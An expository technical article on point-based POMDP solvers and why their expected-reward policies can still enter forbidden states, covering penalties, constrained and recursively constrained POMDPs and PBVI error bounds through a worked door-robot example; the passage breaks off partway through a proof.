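# Why offline point-based POMDP policies can fail to guarantee safety, and how online safety layers are added to them

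## How a policy is computed in advance when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must choose actions without seeing the true state of the world. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it further. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought those techniques to artificial intelligence. Engineers have since applied POMDPs to problems such as robot navigation, machine maintenance and aircraft collision avoidance.

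Point-based solvers compute an agent's policy before the agent starts, using a finite sample of the situations it might face. They aim for a high expected reward. In many applications, however, some states are forbidden. For example, a robot must not hit a person, and a vehicle must not run onto rocks. A policy can have a near-optimal expected reward and still occasionally enter a forbidden state. Engineers who need a stronger assurance add a safety layer, which is any run-time check that can block, replace or correct the policy's action. Both this weakness and its remedies depend on how solvers compute policies and what they store.

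### The model and the belief

A POMDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and a finite set Z of observations. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent then receives observation o. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, normally below one, once for each step it lies in the future. The planner is given all of this in advance, but the agent cannot observe the state directly.

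The running example is a robot in front of a door that is clear or blocked, with probability 0.5 each. "Go" gives a reward of 10 if the door is clear and −1,000 if it is blocked, because the robot collides. "Detour" gives 2 either way. "Look" gives −1 and returns a reading, clear or blocked, that is right 90% of the time. Looking does not change the door, there is no discounting, and the run ends when the robot goes or detours. The example is similar to the tiger problem, a standard teaching case in which an agent listens at two doors before opening one.

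Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief: a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = η · O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum is the probability of arriving in s′, before accounting for the observation. The factor O weights this probability by how likely the observation is in s′, and η rescales the results so they add up to one.

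The door's state doesn't change, so T leaves the belief unchanged. Suppose the first reading is clear. The blocked state gets weight 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the clear state 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the probability of a blocked door falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Each further clear reading multiplies the odds in favour of a clear door by nine, and each blocked reading divides them by nine, so the robot needs to remember only k, the number of clear readings minus the number of blocked ones. The probability of a blocked door is 1/(1 + 9^k), which shrinks quickly as k grows but never reaches zero. For k = 1, 2 and 3, it is 1/10, 1/82 and 1/730.

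A policy π is a rule that assigns an action π(b) to every belief b. An agent loses nothing by acting on the belief and forgetting the history behind it, since the belief already holds everything in the history that bears on the future. Starting from b, the policy earns the expected discounted reward

J(b) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) ]

and an optimal policy makes this number as large as possible from the initial belief b₀. An offline policy, or stored policy, is one that a solver computes before the agent starts and that the agent only looks up afterwards.

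Tracking the belief takes less computation than finding an optimal policy. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, cite robots that update beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact optimal policies appear to be infeasible to compute for more than a few dozen states.

### Alpha-vectors and the cost of an exact solution

One fixed plan for the door is to look once, then go through if the reading is clear and detour if it is blocked. If the door is in fact clear, the plan earns −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.2 on average. If it is blocked, the plan earns −1 + 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 2 = −99.2 on average. The pair (8.2, −99.2) is an alpha-vector, a list of one plan's expected values in each state. The plan's value at a given belief is the sum of these entries, each weighted by the probability of its state. When the two states are equally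 likely, that value is −45.5, so this is a bad plan for a robot that has not looked yet.

Each alpha-vector α carries the first action of its plan as a label. Given a set Γ of them, the best value available at belief b is

V(b) = max over α in Γ of Σ_s α(s) · b(s)

Each vector defines a straight line over the space of beliefs (or a flat surface, with more than two states), and V is the highest of these at each belief. Edward Sondik showed in 1971 that a finite set of vectors represents the optimal value exactly for any finite number of steps. For an endless run with discounting, a finite set can still approximate the optimal value arbitrarily closely.

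The size of that set is a problem because an exact algorithm builds longer plans out of shorter ones. A plan for t steps consists of a first action and, for each observation that may follow it, one of the plans for t − 1 steps. There are |A| first actions and |Γ| possible continuations after each of |Z| observations, so one step can turn |Γ| vectors into |A||Γ|^|Z|. With three actions, two observations and two initial vectors, the count can rise to 12, then 432, then 559,872, then about 940 billion.

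Many of these vectors lie below the others at every belief, and an algorithm can delete them without loss. But testing a single vector requires solving a linear program with one variable per state and one constraint per vector. Pineau and colleagues write that good pruning often reduces the growth to a plain exponential in practice. In the worst case, the computing time is still doubly exponential in the number of steps.

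*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) models the maintenance of systems with four deteriorating components, each with three damage states, three possible actions and three possible inspection results. Each system has 81 joint states, 81 joint actions and 81 joint observations. By the formula above, a single exact step from just two vectors could produce 81 × 2^81 vectors, or roughly 2 × 10^26. A point-based solver still found near-optimal policies, but four components was the largest system for which it could.

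### The point-based backup

A point-based solver works with a finite set B of sampled beliefs rather than all beliefs, and for each sampled belief it keeps only the vector that is best there. An operation called the backup produces these vectors. At a sampled belief b, with a current set Γ, it runs as follows.

1. For every action a and observation o, compute the belief that would follow, and find the vector in Γ with the highest value at that belief. Write α_ao for it.
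2. For every action a, assemble a new vector from these continuations: α_a(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ_o Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · O(s′, a, o) · α_ao(s′).
3. Compare the new vectors at b itself, keep the one with the highest value there, label it with its action and add it to Γ.

The point-based backup takes less computation than the exact method because its first step picks only the best continuation for the given belief after each observation, instead of forming every combination of continuations across observations. A round of backups over B takes polynomial time, and in the basic version of the method, the set of vectors never grows larger than B.

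In the door example, the solver starts with the vectors for going, (10, −1,000), and for detouring, (2, 2). It then backs up the belief reached after two clear readings, where the probability that the door is blocked is 1/82. If the robot looks again and the reading is clear, the probability falls to 1/730, where going is worth 8.62 and detouring is worth 2. If the reading is blocked, the probability returns to 1/10, where going is worth −91 and detouring is better. The best plan after looking is therefore to go if the reading is clear and detour if it is blocked, which gives the vector (8.2, −99.2) from above. This plan was very poor at the even belief, but here it is worth 6.89, more than detouring (2) or going at once (−2.32), so the solver adds its vector with the label "look".

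The next backup is at the belief after one clear reading. A second clear reading leads to the belief just backed up, whose value is 6.89, and a blocked reading leads to the even belief, where the detour is still the best stored plan. The new vector is (6.58, −9.12), which gives a value of 5.01 at a blocked probability of 0.1. A third backup, at the even belief, yields (5.12, −0.11) and a value of 2.51. Its plan is to go once three readings in a row are clear and to detour at the first blocked one. A second round over the same three beliefs finds plans that can continue after a blocked reading, which raises the value at the even belief to 2.69. With further rounds, this value approaches 2.73.

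If the sample had contained only the even belief, the solver would not have found that looking is worthwhile. After one clear reading, the best stored plan is still the detour, so looking appears to cost 1 and gain nothing. The backup returns "detour" however many times the solver repeats it, and the plan's value stays at 2. The solver can find the benefit of looking only if it also samples beliefs reached later, so its results depend heavily on which beliefs it samples.

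### Which beliefs the solvers sample

PBVI (point-based value iteration), which Pineau and colleagues first published in 2003, alternates between running backups and enlarging B. It usually starts from the initial belief alone and roughly doubles the set each time. Pineau and colleagues compare five ways of choosing the new points. The crudest draws beliefs at random from the whole space, which works with fewer than about 20 states but fails with a hundred or more. The others use only reachable beliefs, which are those that some sequence of actions and observations can produce from b₀. For each point in B, one of these methods simulates every action for one step and keeps the resulting belief farthest from all existing points. The method that did best in their tests adds the belief with the largest estimated reduction in an error bound, weighted by the probability of reaching that belief.

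*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012, an online edition of their 2004 conference paper) presents HSVI, an algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value at each belief and uses the gap between them to guide its sampling. The alpha-vectors supply the lower bound, and the upper bound starts from the value the agent could obtain if it saw the state. From b₀, the algorithm follows a single path of actions and observations, then backs up the beliefs along it in reverse order. At each step of the path, it takes the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is actually poor, further work will lower its upper bound until another action has a higher one, whereas choosing by the lower bound could leave the mistake undetected forever. The algorithm then follows the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap, based on the observation's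 probability and the gap at the belief it leads to. It stops when the gap at b₀ falls below a chosen ε, which limits the policy's regret from b₀, that is, how much less expected reward it earns than the best possible policy.

At the door, these rules lead directly to the useful beliefs that PBVI would miss if it sampled only the starting point. A robot that saw the state would earn 10 at a clear door and 2 at a blocked one, so the initial upper bound at the even belief is 6. The upper bound for looking first is 5, which is still above the 2 for an immediate detour, so the algorithm looks. The upper and lower bounds are 9.2 and 2 after a clear reading, and 2.8 and 2 after a blocked one. The two readings are equally likely, so the algorithm follows the clear one, where the gap between the bounds is nine times as wide.

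SARSOP (successive approximations of the reachable space under optimal policies) narrows the search further. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008), in *SARSOP*, observe that an optimal agent visits only a small part of the beliefs that it could reach. Knowing this part in advance would be about as good as knowing the solution, so SARSOP approximates it. It uses the action and observation rules of HSVI and adds two techniques. First, it predicts the value of a new belief from the values of similar ones, and continues down a path beyond the usual stopping point if the prediction suggests an improvement at b₀. Second, when the bounds prove one action inferior to another at some belief, it discards all the sampled beliefs reached through the inferior action.

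In the 2008 experiments, SARSOP was faster than an improved version of HSVI on five of six robot tasks. On an underwater navigation problem with 2,653 states, SARSOP reached in 72 seconds a reward that the improved HSVI took 720 seconds to reach. On a rock-sampling task with 12,545 states, the improved HSVI was faster, taking 250 seconds to SARSOP's 400. Both solvers are still used. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) uses off-the-shelf SARSOP to compute when to announce a new completion date, and *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) builds on HSVI for agents whose observations are images.

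The selection rules all favour beliefs that can change the expected reward from b₀, and a belief that only an improbable observation can produce changes it little. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012), the follow-up that introduced the improved HSVI, notes that solvers of the time tended to neglect beliefs behind low-probability transitions. When Smith and Simmons tried treating all possible transitions alike, performance got worse. The neglect is sensible for a planner that maximises average reward, but it matters for safety because accidents often begin with an improbable observation.

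Kurniawati and colleagues warn that a policy computed by SARSOP may "slightly veer off" from the region the solver sampled, into places where the value approximation is poor. SARSOP therefore deletes a vector only if other vectors beat it both at each sampled belief and in a small neighbourhood around that belief. This protects against small deviations.

### Two ways to execute the stored policy

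The solver outputs the set Γ, in which each vector is labeled with an action. The simplest way to use Γ is to track the belief, find the vector with the highest value at the current belief, and take the action on its label. Finding the vector requires one weighted sum per vector at each step.

The alternative is one-step lookahead, which gives every action a value of its own:

Q(b, a) = Σ_s R(s, a) · b(s) + γ · Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) · V(b_ao)

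Here b_ao is the belief after action a and observation o, and V is the value the stored vectors give at that belief. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. It must now compute a new belief for every pair of action and observation, which takes longer, and much longer when there are many observations.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose the solver in the door example had stopped after its second backup, with the vectors for go and detour and two "look" vectors, (8.2, −99.2) and (6.58, −9.12). At the even belief the "look" vectors are worth −45.5 and −1.27, so the detour vector is best, and a robot that follows that vector's label takes the detour without ever looking. With lookahead, a clear reading leads to a belief worth 5.01 and a blocked one to a belief worth 2, so looking is worth −1 + 0.5 × 5.01 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.51. A robot using lookahead therefore looks, in effect computing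 the missing third backup at its current belief.

Bhustali and colleagues chose lookahead for their maintenance policies because SARSOP had backed up only a finite set of beliefs. They reason that the label of the best vector may therefore be wrong at a belief outside the region an optimal agent would visit, or at any belief if the solver has not converged. Lookahead reduces this problem but does not remove it, because V at the next belief still comes from the same stored vectors. Lookahead also ranks all the actions, whereas the best vector gives only one, so a safety layer that forbids the first choice can fall back on the second.

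Reading off the label is still common. *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins* (Najafi and Mirzaei, 2026) uses PBVI in this way to maintain a digital twin, a virtual model that engineers keep in step with a physical system. The hidden state is one of four error regimes: normal operation, a noisy sensor, a change in the plant's dynamics, or drift. The six actions range from doing nothing to re-estimating the plant model. Observations come from a classifier that identifies normal operation and drift correctly more than 99% of the time but a noisy sensor only 21% of the time. It misclassifies most of the other noisy-sensor cases as normal operation.

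With four states, the space of beliefs has only three dimensions, so Najafi and Mirzaei could spread about 200 points over all of it: the four certain beliefs, midpoints and centres between them, and some 185 random draws. After 500 rounds, the solver had kept about 108 distinct vectors. In simulation, the policy achieved roughly 95% of the reward of a controller that sees the true regime. The values kept fluctuating by about 0.01 from round to round, so Najafi and Mirzaei judged convergence by whether the chosen action at each sampled belief had stopped changing, which happened within the first few dozen rounds. This is a reasonable test for average performance, but it covers only the sampled beliefs.

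### The optimal policy for the door

The door problem is small enough to solve by hand, so the effect of the reward can be separated from any solver error. Let p be the probability that the door is blocked. Going earns 10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p on average, which exceeds the detour's reward of 2 only when p is below 8/1,010, or 0.0079. After two more clear readings than blocked ones, p is 0.0122, which is still too high. A lead of three lowers p to 0.00137, which is below the threshold.

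It remains to decide when looking is worth its price. Write V₀, V₁ and V₂ for the optimal values at leads of zero, one and two, and suppose that the robot goes at a lead of three, worth 10 − 1,010/730 = 8.62, and detours once blocked readings lead by one. The probability that the next reading is clear is 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 at the three leads, so

V₀ = −1 + 0.5 · V₁ + 0.5 · 2

V₁ = −1 + 0.82 · V₂ + 0.18 · V₀

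V₂ = −1 + 0.89 · 8.62 + 0.11 · V₁

The solution is V₀ = 2.73, V₁ = 5.45 and V₂ = 7.27. We can check the assumed stopping points by comparing all three actions at each lead, where "look" means looking once and then acting optimally.

| Lead of clear readings | Probability of a blocked door | Go | Detour | Look | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9 | −899 | 2 | 1.13 | Detour |
| 0 | 0.5 | −495 | 2 | 2.73 | Look |
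| 1 | 0.1 | −91 | 2 | 5.45 | Look |
| 2 | 0.0122 | −2.32 | 2 | 7.27 | Look |
| 3 | 0.00137 | 8.62 | 2 | 8.59 | Go |

At a lead of three, going beats looking again by only 0.03 in expected reward, although another look would make a collision about nine times less likely if the robot then went. The optimal robot looks 2.2 times on average, goes in about 45% of runs and detours in the rest. Its average reward is 2.73, compared with 2 for a robot that detours immediately.

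Some of the doors it drives at are blocked. At a blocked door, the probability of three wrong readings in a row is 0.001. Longer sequences that include correct readings can also give wrong readings a lead of three, which raises the total probability to 8/6,560, or one in 820. Half of all doors are blocked, so about 0.06% of runs end in a collision. Over 1,000 independent runs, the probability of at least one collision is about 46%.

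None of this is visible in the stored values. The alpha-vector for the optimal plan is (5.92, −0.47). Its second entry, the value at a blocked door, is the sum of −1.22 for collisions, +2.00 for detours and −1.24 for looks, but the vector stores only the total. A plan that never collided but looked a little more often could have the same entry.

A hard constraint requires that the probability of reaching a forbidden state be zero. At this door, only policies that never try to go through satisfy it, because a blocked door can also produce any finite run of clear readings. The best of these policies detours immediately and earns 2. A solver that maximises expected reward instead returns the policy that earns 2.73, which collides about once in 1,640 runs. Even a perfect solver would return this policy, because it is optimal for expected reward.

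## Why penalties and average-cost limits do not express a hard constraint

A hard constraint is the strictest of three safety requirements that engineers place on a policy. Let F be the set of forbidden states. For a policy π that starts from the belief b₀, the requirements are:

- Hard constraint: Pr(s_t ∈ F for some t | π, b₀) = 0
- Chance constraint: Pr(s_t ∈ F for some t | π, b₀) ≤ Δ
- Expected-cost constraint: E[ Σ_t γ^t · C(s_t, a_t) | π, b₀ ] ≤ ĉ

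The designer chooses the limits Δ and ĉ, and C(s, a) is the nonnegative cost of taking action a in state s. Hard constraints "must hold always, not just on average" (*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*). *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* treats the other two requirements as separate planning problems.

In the door example, a policy could keep looking until clear readings outnumber blocked readings by k and then go, but detour as soon as blocked readings outnumber clear ones by one. Starting from the even belief, this policy collides with probability 4/(9^(k+1) − 1).

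| Policy | Probability of a collision | Average reward | Meets the hard constraint | Meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour at once | 0 | 2.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Go at a lead of five | 1 in 133,000 | 2.21 | No | Yes |
| Go at a lead of four | 1 in 14,800 | 2.71 | No | Yes |
| Go at a lead of three | 1 in 1,640 | 2.73 | No | Yes |
| Go at a lead of two | 1 in 182 | −1.59 | No | No |
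| Go at once | 1 in 2 | −495 | No | No |

The last column covers both a chance constraint and an expected-cost constraint that counts each collision as 1. They agree here because a run contains at most one collision and there is no discounting. They would differ for a robot that has ten collisions in 1% of its runs and none in the others, because the probability of a collision in a run is 0.01 but the expected number of collisions is 0.1.

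If every forbidden state has a positive cost and costs are never negative, an expected-cost limit of zero is equivalent to a hard constraint, because the expected cost can be zero only if the probability of entering a forbidden state is zero. Any higher limit allows some collisions.

### What a large penalty can achieve

Many designers set no limit and simply make collisions more expensive. If a collision has a reward of −P instead of −1,000, going beats the detour whenever the probability p of a blocked door satisfies

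p < 8 / (10 + P)

For P = 10 million, the threshold is about 0.0000008. It is above zero for every finite penalty, so there is always some belief at which the robot goes through a door that may be blocked.

A large penalty can make a particular robot safe. With P = 10 million, going is better than the detour only at a lead of seven or more. At a clear door, each look adds 0.8 to the lead on average, so reaching seven takes about nine looks, while going earns only 8 more than the detour. Giving up after early blocked readings saves some looks, but not enough to make waiting worthwhile. Among the policies that wait for a lead of k, the best earns about 0.45 from the even belief. The optimal robot detours at once, which meets the hard constraint. Any penalty above roughly 29,500 has this effect from the even belief.

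That figure does not apply to a different starting belief. Suppose the door is blocked with probability one in ten million. Even with P = 10 million, going has an expected reward of 9, so the robot goes without looking. The penalty would have to exceed about 3.5 trillion before this robot took the detour. The required penalty also depends on how much reward the robot loses by looking. If it lost none, no finite penalty would make it take the detour, because it could keep looking until the remaining risk was negligible and get an average reward close to 6.

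There are settings in which penalties do come with a guarantee. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study systems whose state the controller can see and whose dynamics are deterministic. They prove that a finite penalty always suffices to keep the optimal controller safe wherever safety is possible, provided there is an upper limit on how long a doomed system can put off failure. Any larger penalty works as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives an explicit condition for a similar setting, in which the agent pays the penalty at every step after a failure:

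penalty > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and H is the maximum number of steps before an unavoidable failure occurs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty must exceed about 7 for H = 20 and about 37,600 for H = 100. Massiani and colleagues derive a threshold with the same exponential growth, and acknowledge that the values needed to compute it are often difficult to obtain.

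With random transitions, the threshold depends on how different the available policies are. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive the following reward for unsafe states in a fully observed model:

(R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability

The diameter is the longest expected time any policy takes to finish. The controllability is the smallest difference between two policies' probabilities of finishing safely, measured from the starting state where they differ most. With any reward below this value (or below R_min, if that is lower), an optimal policy minimises the probability of failure, though the minimum may not be zero. As the controllability approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit.

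This happens at the door if we treat each belief as a state. Waiting for a lead of 20 and waiting for a lead of 21 are different policies with almost the same risk, and the gap in risk keeps shrinking as the lead grows. The controllability is therefore zero, and no single penalty works for every starting belief.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that overly large penalties slow learning. In a point-based solver, such penalties also loosen the error bounds. Undurti and How (2010) found in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs* that penalties gave poor solutions even in a relatively simple planning problem.

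Penalties are also an awkward way to express a limit above zero. As P rises past about 1,028, the robot's optimal policy at the door changes from going at a lead of three to going at a lead of four. Suppose the designer will accept one collision in 10,000 runs. The first policy breaks this limit and the second is safer than necessary. The best policy within the limit picks between them at random, going at a lead of three in about 6% of runs. At the switching point, both policies and all mixtures of them are equally good, so a solver could return any of them, including those that break the limit. At any other penalty, the right mixture is not optimal. Massiani and colleagues show more generally that when some risk is allowed, there may be no penalty for which every optimal policy is also the best policy within the limit.

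### Constrained POMDPs

A constrained POMDP keeps reward and cost separate. It has one or more cost functions C_k, and the planner maximises the expected discounted reward from b₀ while keeping the expected cost for each C_k within its own limit ĉ_k. Instead of guessing a penalty, the designer can state a limit in familiar terms, such as the rate at which a radio device interferes with a licensed user.

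*Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) adapted PBVI to this problem. Its solver stores two alpha-vectors for each plan, one for reward and one for cost. In the door example, suppose we replace the −1,000 in the reward with a separate cost of 1 for each collision. Going at a lead of three then has the reward vector (5.92, 0.75) and the cost vector (0, 0.00122), and going at a lead of four has (4.81, 0.75) and (0, 0.000135). At the even belief, the first plan has an expected reward of 3.34 and an expected cost of 0.00061, and the second has an expected reward of 2.78 and an expected cost of 0.000068.

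Neither plan is better in both respects, so the solver cannot discard either one. Many pairs may be worth keeping at the same belief, and their number can explode again. Kim and colleagues therefore also track how much cost the agent may still incur. This amount, the admissible cost d, starts at ĉ and changes after each action:

d_{t+1} = (d_t − C(b_t, a_t)) / γ

C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a at belief b. The solver samples pairs (b, d) instead of beliefs alone. At each pair it solves a linear program, choosing a probability w_i for each stored plan i so as to

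maximise Σ_i w_i · (α_i,reward · b) subject to Σ_i w_i · (α_i,cost · b) ≤ d

where the probabilities add up to one. With the two door plans and d = 0.0001, the program gives the first plan a probability of 0.06 and the second 0.94, for a reward of 2.81. With K constraints, a solution needs at most K + 1 plans, so the solver never stores more than K + 1 pairs per sample.

A backup solves the same kind of program for each possible next observation. Kim and colleagues hold the continuation after each observation to the same remaining allowance. They note that the problem does not require a shared allowance, but using one avoids comparing all combinations of continuations.

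The agent also solves the program at run time. It draws a plan at random using the probabilities w_i, resets d to the expected cost of that plan, and takes the plan's first action. In 6% of runs at the door, this reset raises d from 0.0001 to 0.00061, so the limit holds only on average over the draw.

The advantage of randomising can be large. In a three-state test problem with a cost limit of 0.95, the best deterministic policy earned 0.81 and a randomised one earned 0.95. Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a dialogue system that sells plane tickets, with 1,945 states and a limit on the expected cost of issuing a wrong ticket. With a tighter limit, the system asked more questions before issuing a ticket. In another test, they set a limit of 0.2 on the probability of a false alarm and expressed it as a discounted cost with γ = 0.95. This is only an approximation, because with discounting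 a false alarm after 20 steps counts as 0.36 of an alarm.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can violate even the average limit, because the solver approximates the cost from sampled beliefs, just as PBVI approximates the reward. They suggest using upper bounds on the cost where a violation would be serious, although the simpler version gave "fairly good results" in their experiments.

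The formulation is still in use, and it does lower average cost. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares reference policies for an agent crossing a grid with unsafe cells, under a cost limit of about 0.692. An unconstrained SARSOP policy earned a reward of 3.898 at a cost of 1.302, nearly twice the limit. An approximately optimal constrained policy earned 3.426 at a cost of 0.684.

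### The two tunnels

A policy can meet the limit on average and still behave badly after particular observations. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a rover in a cave. Driving over rocks damages the rover's wheels and incurs a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. There is no discounting.

The rover can take route B straight away, for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 5. Or it can approach tunnel A, which is rocky with probability 0.5, and observe the terrain with 80% accuracy before choosing again. Driving through tunnel A earns a reward of 12.

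1. Half the time, the rover observes rocks. The probability that tunnel A is rocky rises to 0.8, and the expected cost of driving through it is 8.
2. The other half of the time, it observes no rocks. The probability falls to 0.2 and the expected cost to 2.
3. A policy that enters tunnel A in both cases has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is exactly the limit.
4. This policy earns 12, more than any alternative that meets the limit, so it is optimal.

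When the rover observes rocks, it has not yet incurred any cost and could still take an action that keeps the expected cost within 5. The optimal policy nevertheless sends it into the tunnel, at an expected cost of 8. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

They attribute it to the problem formulation, because any solver that finds the true optimum will return this policy. Restricting the solver to deterministic policies does not help, since this one is already deterministic. The limit applies only at b₀, so a low cost after one observation can offset a high cost after another. If the cost after observing no rocks were 3 instead of 2, the average would be 5.5 and the policy would exceed the limit. Whether the rover may enter the tunnel after observing rocks thus depends on what it would have done after an observation it did not receive. Ordinary dynamic programming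 solves each later decision separately, which is impossible here.

Replanning along the way causes a different problem. If the rover observes rocks and replans with the same limit of 5, it chooses the lower-cost action. But it approached tunnel A only because the original plan was to go through whether or not it observed rocks. In simulation, a replanning rover earned 6.12 on average, less than the 10 it would have earned by taking route B at the start.

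*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) also argues that a cumulative cost averaged over observations is not sufficient to assure safety. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) similarly criticizes the usual chance constraint because it averages over state trajectories and is not stated in terms of the beliefs the agent reaches later.

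The same weakness appears in the door example. Going at a lead of three meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, because the overall risk is 1 in 1,640. But when the robot goes, the probability that the door is blocked is 1 in 730. The overall risk is lower because it also averages in the runs that end in a detour.

### A limit after every history

Ho and colleagues propose the recursively constrained POMDP, which applies the limit at every history the policy can reach. Let W(h_t) be the discounted expected cost of the actions taken in history h_t, and let V_C(b_t) be the expected cost still to come. The policy must satisfy

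W(h_t) + γ^t · V_C(b_t) ≤ ĉ

for every reachable h_t. Equivalently, V_C(b_t) must never exceed an allowance d(h_t), which starts at ĉ and follows the same recursion as the admissible cost of Kim and colleagues. The 2011 solver used that quantity to guide an approximation, whereas here it is part of the problem itself.

In the cave, the rover's allowance is still 5 after it observes rocks, so it may not enter tunnel A, which has an expected cost of 8. The best policy is now to take route B at the start and earn 10. At the door, a limit of 1 in 1,000 rules out going at a lead of three, so the robot waits for a lead of four.

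The change also simplifies the theory. If any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy is deterministic, and dynamic programming works again once the planner tracks the allowance along with the belief. Ho and colleagues used this to build ARCS, a point-based algorithm that samples histories partly with SARSOP's rules and partly at random. If ARCS terminates, its policy meets the limits and is within a chosen ε of optimal, but it may never terminate.

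They compared ARCS with CGCP, a constrained solver that calls SARSOP repeatedly, and with their own implementation of the 2011 method, CPBVI. A violation is a run in which the allowance falls below zero. Each cell gives the violation rate, average reward and average cost, in that order.

| Problem | Cost limit | CGCP | CPBVI | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tunnel example | 5 | 51%; 12.00; 5.19 | 0%; 8.39; 4.38 | 0%; 10.00; 5.00 |
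| Tiger problem with a cost for listening | 3 | 75%; −1.69; 3.00 | 15%; −11.11; 2.58 | 0%; −5.75; 2.98 |
| Rock sampling, 3,201 states | 1 | 41%; 11.98; 1.00 | 0%; 0.00; 0.00 | 0%; 11.77; 0.95 |
| Rock sampling, 12,545 states | 1 | 36%; 10.78; 0.95 | 0%; 0.00; 0.00 | 0%; 6.61; 0.96 |
| Larger tunnel problem | 1 | 50%; 1.61; 1.01 | 90%; 1.92; 1.62 | 0%; 1.03; 0.44 |

CGCP kept its average cost close to the limit, as its formulation requires, but violated the stricter condition in 36% to 75% of runs. The comparison favours ARCS in one respect, since neither of the other solvers aims to satisfy that condition, but it shows that the tunnel example is not an isolated case. ARCS's loss of reward ranged from almost nothing on the smaller rock-sampling problem to over a third on the larger one and on the larger tunnel problem. Part of that loss may come from the algorithm rather than the stricter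 limits. ARCS stores a tree of histories instead of alpha-vectors, and with the limits effectively removed, it reached a reward of 14.9 in 300 seconds on the smaller rock-sampling problem, where SARSOP reached 23.9.

The new condition is still a limit on an average. In the cave, it would allow the rover to enter tunnel A after observing no rocks, at an expected cost of 2. In one in five such cases, the tunnel is rocky and the cost is 10, twice the limit. At the door, the robot that waits for a lead of four still collides once in about 14,800 runs. Ho and colleagues intended this compromise. They say a worst-case constraint may be too conservative when the state is uncertain, and suggest limits on probability or other risk measures for applications where limiting an average is not enough.

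Discounting weakens the condition further, because the formula divides the allowance by γ at every step. Suppose a collision costs 1, the limit is 0.001 and γ is 0.95. After 135 steps without any expected cost, the allowance exceeds 1, so even a certain collision would then satisfy the limit.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) avoids this growth by requiring that, after every history, the expected discounted cost from that point on not exceed a threshold θ(s) that depends only on the current state s. A robot that reaches a crowded area must therefore keep its future collision risk within the threshold for that area, however little risk it has taken so far.

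Under these limits, the best action can depend on the history even though the agent can see the state. In one example, a run starts in either of two states, both of which lead to a third state where an action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is zero for runs that start in the first state and one for runs that start in the second. A policy based only on the current state can never take the action, because it would break the limit for runs that started in the first state. A policy that also uses the starting state can take the action in the half of runs that started in the second.

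Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. For policies with memory, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most δ. They prove these results only for fully observed models, and their limits also apply to expected costs.

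## What the error bounds of point-based solvers promise and what they leave out

The comparison of policies at the door assumed that a solver could always find the best one. A point-based solver usually returns a suboptimal policy. Several theorems bound how much expected reward this policy can lose relative to the best one, but they do not directly bound how often it enters a forbidden state.

### The bound for PBVI

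Pineau and colleagues proved such a bound for PBVI. Let δ be the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled belief, where the distance between two beliefs is the sum, over all states, of the differences in probability. After any number of rounds, the stored values differ from those of exact backups by at most

error ≤ (R_max − R_min) · δ / (1 − γ)²

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest single-step rewards. Stopping after t rounds adds a separate error, which shrinks in proportion to γ^t.

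In the door example, the error comes from beliefs the solver did not sample. Suppose the robot can only go or detour, and the solver has sampled one belief, in which the door is blocked with probability 0.001. Going is worth 8.99 there, so the solver keeps the vector for going, (10, −1,000), and drops the one for detouring, (2, 2). If the robot later reaches a belief with a blocked probability of 0.02, going is worth −10.2 and detouring is worth 2. The robot still goes, because it has no other vector, and loses 12.2 in expected reward compared with detouring.

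The proof limits this loss for any pair of beliefs.

1. Let b′ be the belief with the largest loss and b the nearest sampled belief. Let α be the vector stored for b, and α′ the missing vector that would be best at b′. The loss is at most (α′ − α) · b′.
2. At b, the stored vector is at least as good as the missing one, so (α′ − α) · b is zero or negative. Subtracting it cannot lower the total, so the loss is at most (α′ − α) · (b′ − b).
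3. This product is at most the largest difference between matching entries of the two vectors, multiplied by the distance between the two beliefs.
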